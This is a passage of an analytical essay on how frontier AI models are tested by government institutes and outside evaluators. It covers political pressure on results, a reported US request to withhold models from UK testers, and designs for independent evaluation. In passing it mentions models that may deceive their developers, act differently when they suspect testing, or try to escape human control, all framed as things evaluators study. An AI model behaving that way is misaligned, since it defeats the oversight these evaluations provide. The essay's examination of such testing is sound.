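Some people told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official quoted by The Information said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the institute's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI.

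The events of June 2026 support this argument. According to Transformer, CAISI appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before export controls took it off the market, and Fall was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Yet the tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, which presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over. A tester included in those discussions might at least have corrected factual mistakes.

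UK AISI also has close ties to its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and a former official of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, has served as its interim director. According to Transformer, it has more influence across government than CAISI does. It has still published unwelcome findings, although the companies it criticises are mostly American, which makes candour easier for a British government.

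### How political pressure changes the meaning of a result

Critics of the new American arrangement fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the industry. There is no public evidence that anyone has done so. But rivals and the public cannot check results they never see, so even a suspicion of interference makes the findings less useful to them.

Suppose 20 of every 100 models are dangerous, and an honest tester warns about 16 of these and, by mistake, about 8 of the 80 safe ones. A model with a warning then has a 16 in 24 chance of being dangerous, and a model without one has a 4 in 76 chance. The table shows what happens if officials suppress half the warnings, or if they turn half the clean results into warnings to punish a company they dislike.

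| | Chance of danger after a warning | Chance of danger after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Honest tester | 67% | 5% |
| Half of warnings suppressed | 67% | 14% |
| Half of clean results turned into warnings | 29% | 5% |

An administration could use the testing body to protect some companies and punish others, which would make clean results for the first group less reassuring and warnings about the second less alarming. The developer of a tested model can compare the findings with its own data, but its rivals would have to guess which kind of pressure had influenced the results.

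### Washington's request about British testing

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on 1 September 2026. According to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the company had left UK AISI out of its pre-release evaluations. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, said that an institute that relies on companies to volunteer "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* suggested that the omission might have been a single decision, since UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days before, and that the next launch would show whether it was a policy.

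*OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them.

Politico's report of the request relied on a person familiar with the matter and a senior American official, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. All three sources are unnamed, but because officials from both governments confirmed it, the request is better supported than the changes reported inside the US institute that autumn.

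The American official said that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A model that is good at hacking could expose flaws in American networks, so repairing those first makes some sense. It is unclear how long the policy had existed, or whether American agencies had also received GPT-6 Astra before partners did.

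It is also unclear who decided to withhold Mythos 5.1. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it, but *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the restriction to the White House. Anthropic said at launch that only American organisations had access and that it was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. This suggests that the government was involved three weeks before the request became public.

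On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its position after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Butcher writes that the restored access also covered Google DeepMind's models. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI has since published tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is consistent with the report.

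The 17-day interruption that Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. For Mythos 5.1, the gap between launch and the reported reversal was 40 days.

### Two testers and one government's consent

The American and British institutes depend on the same few companies, which are subject to American law, so the British institute is less of a backup than it appears. Earlier in 2026, according to Stan, the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. A company that had seen this would probably not treat a US government request about British testers as optional.

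Suppose that each institute has a 10% chance of being unable to test a given model for reasons of its own, such as a lack of staff. If those reasons are independent, neither tests the model 1% of the time. Now add a 5% chance of a political decision that stops both. The chance that neither tests the model becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

Most of the remaining risk then comes from the shared cause, and better staffing at either institute would barely reduce it.

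American agencies kept their access in September, so some testing continued. But because the US institute's results were private, a rival developer would have lost nearly all the government evidence it could read.

Letting American agencies go first also leaves British testers less time, even if they eventually get the model. If a developer allows 30 days for testing before a launch and the American review takes 20, UK AISI has 10 days left, which may be too few for thorough elicitation.

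Politico's sources said the request about UK AISI came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Its head, Cairncross, was among the officials who reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing in June, and is one of the two people said to co-manage CAISI. If the reports are right, one White House office could affect what both institutes test and what the public learns from them.

A British law could require companies to submit models before selling them in Britain, as Newton-Rex would like, but it could not override an American export ban. A company subject to both might keep its models out of Britain.

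### The NSA director's two roles

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA director helps set the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that this concentrates authority without any outside check, because nobody with the right expertise can catch mistakes. It also objects that the government has no public criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" that receive models early.

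The organisation proposes that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are non-profit laboratories that work mainly for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and suitable staff. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the heads of the NSA and CISA.

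The proposed extra review would give the NSA a technical second opinion and protect the assessors from commercial pressure. It would do less to protect them from political pressure, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already funds their work. The NSA itself sponsors one of the proposed assessors, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing. The review would also have to fit within the order's 30-day limit, unless it began earlier.

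### Protections at other technical agencies

Other bodies that produce politically awkward facts have legal protections that the AI institutes lack.

| Body | Leaders' terms | Budget | Duty to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National Transportation Safety Board | Five years, with dismissal only for cause | Annual; Congress sees its request at the same time as the White House | Reports on accidents it investigates |
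| US Bureau of Labor Statistics | Four years | Annual, from Congress | Employment figures every month |
| US Federal Reserve Board | Fourteen years, with dismissal only for cause | Its own income | Reports to Congress twice a year |
| UK Office for Budget Responsibility | Five years; a parliamentary committee can veto a dismissal | Allocation from the Treasury | At least two forecasts a year |
| US AI institute | No fixed term | Annual, within NIST | None |

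Fixed terms have not reliably protected officials from dismissal. In August 2025 Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, hours after a weak jobs report and well before the end of her term. That spring he had removed Alvin Brown from the transportation safety board, despite the law's limits on dismissal. The Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that Congress could not impose such limits for the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An institute that only tests models has much less power than that bureau, but its director could not count on serving a full term.

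A duty to publish makes it harder for officials to suppress results unnoticed. The Bureau of Labor Statistics kept releasing employment figures after McEntarfer's dismissal, and a missing month would have been obvious. An AI institute could likewise be required to publish at least a short result within a set period after each model release, with the dangerous details removed. CAISI had no such duty in June 2026, so officials could halt its reports with an instruction.

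Testers also need a right of access. The Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts that the British Treasury relies on, and the law entitles it to the government information it needs. A comparable right for UK AISI would have to apply to private companies, most of them foreign. ABC News contrasts AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. That agency can buy its test cars from dealers, so it does not need manufacturers' cooperation. AI testers can also pay to use a released model, but this does not give them access before release or a version without safeguards.

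### Bills to put the institute into law

No dedicated law defines the US institute's tasks. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would do so. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

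Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the institute would need. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's cap on how many technical experts the institute could hire. Transformer points to a House rule that stops such bills from exceeding a spending ceiling, which was then $20 million. The institute had about $15 million to spend in 2026, from its $10 million appropriation and half of a two-year government loan.

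The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would also commission a study of moving the institute out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered placing it in the energy, defence or state department, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose main purpose is economic growth, and that can conflict with restraining a profitable product. The Energy Department has supercomputers and experience with national security. But every department head answers to the president, so a move would change the political pressures on the institute without removing them.

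A broader draft from Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would authorise $100 million and move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It would license private organisations to audit frontier models, and developers would have to hire one but could ignore its recommendations. The draft would also override many state AI laws, and Transformer reported in the summer that it had therefore lost most Democrats' support and nearly all chance of passing in the current Congress.

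Transformer argues that even the narrower bill would insulate the institute from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish. The claim about abolition is more convincing, because neither Roll Call nor Transformer mentions any provision in the bill for a fixed director's term or a duty to publish results. Without those, a president could still remove a director after four days, and officials could still keep the results private. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it before then.

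## One joint assessment or several independent evaluators

Having several organisations evaluate each model can protect developers from the mistakes or politics of a single testing body. In a joint assessment, testers follow a shared plan and produce one set of findings. Independent evaluators choose their own methods and reach their own conclusions. They may catch each other's errors, but the developer can then choose among several opinions.

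### What an extra evaluator is worth

Suppose n evaluators estimate the same quantity. Each has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is then

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)c) ÷ n.

The average of m fully independent evaluators has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent evaluators, the same formula that applies to panels of model judges:

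m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)c).

Five evaluators count as 5 if c is 0, about 2.8 if it is 0.2, and 1.7 if it is 0.5.

Two evaluators with a correlation of 0.2 are worth as much as five with a correlation of 0.5. Adding one evaluator with different tasks, tools and data is therefore better than adding four who largely repeat the first one's tests.

Averaging several evaluators' results works well for estimates, such as how much a model speeds up research, but when they search for flaws, only one of them needs to find each flaw. If each evaluator finds half of a model's serious flaws and their misses are independent, five together miss about 3%. Suppose instead that all five share an approach that cannot detect a fifth of the flaws, and each finds 62.5% of the rest. Each still finds half of the total, but together they miss about 21%. Adding a sixth evaluator with the same approach barely reduces that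 share. Adding one with an unrelated approach, who finds half of what the others missed, reduces it to about 10%.

### Programs that failed together

The best-known test of whether separate teams make different mistakes comes from software. In "N-version programming", several teams write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and the system typically uses the majority answer. Engineers hoped this would make software extremely reliable, because independently written versions should rarely fail at the same time. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

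Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million realistic inputs. Six versions never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. But versions failed on the same input more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independence with 99% confidence.

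A vote among three versions still helped. It failed on about 0.004% of inputs, roughly a seventeenth as often as a single version. If the versions had failed independently, at least two of the three would have failed together on no more than about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.00015%, of inputs. On these figures, the vote failed about 27 times as often as it would have with independent failures.

Many of the faults behind these shared failures looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs, but they caused failures on the same inputs. Every shared failure involved versions from both universities, so separating the programmers by location did not prevent them. The faults of one participant with more than ten years' professional experience coincided with those of a student with none.

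Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who advocated N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment's program was too small and its testing inadequate, and that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. In their own study, identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that programs can fail together without having identical faults, and that they found no evidence that the UCLA study had tested for independence. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had studied 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. In that study, voting cut the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%.

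The critics had a point about scale, since students wrote the 27 versions of the program, which averaged only about 550 lines each. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied, and warned only against relying on the technique where extreme reliability is required.

AI evaluators working independently could make the same mistakes. Keeping them apart stops them from copying each other, but they may still find the same things difficult, such as judging the behaviour of a model that suspects it is being tested. To make their errors less correlated, they need to examine different evidence.

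### Evaluators outside government

Some non-government evaluators examine evidence that a hacking test cannot provide. METR spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR did not ask to try the company's unreleased models. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive the people who build and use them. It tested o1 for OpenAI in 2024 and later tested the first Muse Spark for Meta.

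METR took no payment from Anthropic for its study, but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse data. Apollo started in 2023 with philanthropic money. Such funding avoids the conflict of interest that comes with a fee, but both organisations still need the developer's permission to see anything that is not public. Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, although METR received more access than it had expected.

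In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. The company also named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators. Anthropic had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

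A non-government body can also produce a common assessment. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which took part. Meta joined months before the White House was pressing it to sign a government testing agreement, so a private evaluator may reach a developer that a government has not.

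### Cost, access, security and accountability

| | One joint assessment | Several independent evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | One flaw in the method misleads everyone | Errors partly cancel if methods and data differ |
| Cost | One team and one set of tasks | Each evaluator needs staff, tasks and the developer's time |
| Access | One set of terms, possibly with classified evidence | Separate terms for each evaluator, which the developer can vary |
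| Security | Fewer people hold sensitive material | More organisations for an attacker to target |
| Accountability | One body answers for the findings, but readers have nothing to compare | Readers can compare conclusions if the developer cannot hide any |

METR's study at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Five studies on that scale would take nearly three years of one person's time. A frontier developer could easily afford that, but its engineers would have to answer five sets of questions, and skilled evaluators are scarce. Eleven weeks is far longer than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409, so work this thorough would have to begin well before a model was ready for release.

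Sharing secrets with more organisations increases the risk of theft. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key to its account for using public models. In May they probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security. If each evaluator had a 2% chance of a serious breach in a year, five would have almost a 10% chance of at least one. Evaluators who work only on the developer's premises and computers would add less risk.

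### METR's disagreement with Anthropic

Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for research that AI has dramatically accelerated. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets this threshold when it observes that its models are improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the work. AI must also be a plausible cause of the increase.

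In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. According to Brinsa, in the private version, which METR also read, the company's central estimate was a speedup just below a factor of 2, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

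The data were too uncertain to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's estimate for October was about 2, and METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. The disagreement was largely about how Anthropic had described a borderline number. Evaluators with only the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to 2, no matter how many of them there were.

It is hard to tell whether METR changed Anthropic's mind. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR's review, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, but based this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed.

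METR had raised a related objection in the spring, in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It accepted that the risk described in Anthropic's February report was very low, but found that the report didn't provide enough evidence to show this. It added that the report's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response, which is better evidence of influence than the November filings.

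Readers could not check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions and say where the redactions mattered, so readers knew that evidence was missing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the redactions in exchange for getting the report but suggested that Congress should demand the full version.

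### When outside evaluators differ from each other

Clear public disagreements between outside evaluators about the same model are hard to find. The American and British institutes gave o1 opposite rankings in 2024, but these came from small and different sets of tasks. In a more recent example, The Decoder reported that METR could barely measure Claude Mythos Preview, while the security company Palo Alto Networks warned of autonomous AI attackers. UK AISI found that the model could carry out complete network attacks, but expected these to affect only weak, unprotected networks at first.

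These statements are compatible. METR described the limits of its measurements, Palo Alto Networks described a threat to its customers, and UK AISI described the likely early targets. But a developer that wanted to play down the danger could quote only UK AISI's expectation about weak networks.

METR's figures for Anthropic show how two honest evaluators might have reported different results from much the same evidence. In METR's main analysis, scores on a combined set of benchmarks had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4, and other choices of method gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR published the whole range, so readers could see how much the result depended on the method.

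### Quoting the mildest evaluator

A developer that can choose which result to publish is in the same position as the issuers who chose among rating agencies. Suppose five evaluators each estimate a model's risk, and the developer publishes only the lowest estimate. Each evaluator is right on average, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number of evaluators | Typical error of the average | How far the lowest estimate falls below the truth, on average |
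|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0.45 | 1.16 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.60 | 1.04 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

Making evaluators more independent makes their average estimate more accurate but their mildest estimate more misleading. In every row, the public would be better off with one evaluator whose result was always published than with five whose results the developer could filter.

Contracts can allow this kind of filtering. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of Anthropic's August report, discloses that the company could veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions and allowed publication. But if a company uses such a veto, the public may never learn that the review existed.

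### Assignment, publication and pooled funding

If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluators, the developer cannot pick a lenient one. The best evidence that this works comes from pollution control. In a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, described by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, some factories kept choosing and paying their own environmental auditors. Others got randomly assigned auditors, who received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that someone might recheck their readings. The assigned auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories in that group cut their emissions. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not show the effect of assignment alone. Pollution readings are also much easier to recheck than judgements about a model's risk.

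Publishing every result prevents selective quotation, but some results contain dangerous or commercially sensitive details. A public register could list each evaluation before it starts, as registers of medical trials do. Readers would then notice if a result never appeared, even if the published results left out sensitive details.

With pooled funding, no evaluator loses a fee by displeasing one client. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, funded jointly by frontier developers, that would test models they volunteer up to 30 days before release. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Jake Taylor (2026) objects that this would put measurement inside the institutions being measured. Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort in 2023, says its team lacked the money and access to work alongside developers. Taylor wants Congress to fund teams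 that do this work, and wants the US institute to publish some evaluations in addition to its classified ones.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, pool fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Private auditors would do the technical work under government oversight because, according to the paper, Supreme Court decisions will expose federal agencies to more partisan influence.

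This would prevent a participating company from choosing a lenient auditor, but the company could still decline to participate. The clearinghouse would also be a federal body, open to the same partisan influence as other agencies. An administration could favour a company by controlling who audited it. Assigning auditors by public lottery from all qualified auditors would make such favouritism harder.

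Minimum accreditation standards keep out incompetent auditors, but detailed rules about how to test a model would lead auditors to all use the same methods and make their errors more correlated. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. For now, an accrediting body could judge an auditor's security, finances and technical skill more reliably than it could prescribe the right tests.

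### Testing separately and comparing afterwards

A mixed design would keep the evaluators apart while they worked and bring them together before the release decision:

1. An independent body assigns two or three evaluators with different methods, and lists them in a public register.
2. They all get access to the same version of the model but do not discuss their results.
3. Each lodges a sealed, dated report with its findings, methods and confidence.
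4. The evaluators open the reports together and investigate their disagreements.
5. The developer receives the original reports and a joint explanation of what changed after the comparison. Rivals and the public receive as much of this as is safe.

The sealed reports matter because evaluators who see an earlier result tend to move towards it. Suppose three evaluators have independent errors of equal size. The first publishes, and the other two each report the midpoint between that result and their own. The average of the three reports is then only as accurate as the average of two independent ones. But the reports differ from each other by half as much as they would have without the adjustment, so a reader would probably trust them more.

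Evaluators should investigate some disagreements in their results instead of averaging them. If one evaluator gets a model to complete an attack and two others fail, they should check that the successful run was sound and then find out what the other two missed. For an estimate like METR's, a developer would learn more from the median and the full range than from a negotiated consensus.

Sealed reports would also create a record of how often evaluators made the same mistakes, once later use showed what the models could do. Over many releases, the independent body could estimate c from this record instead of guessing it, and could replace an evaluator whose findings added little to those of the others.

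The joint tests of 2024 came fairly close to this design, although the two institutes did not publicly register sealed findings beforehand. The full design would take longer, perhaps too long for a 30-day window, and would give more people access to the model. A sensible compromise might be to use it only for large increases in capability and rely on a single tester for minor updates. Someone other than the developer would have to decide which updates were minor.
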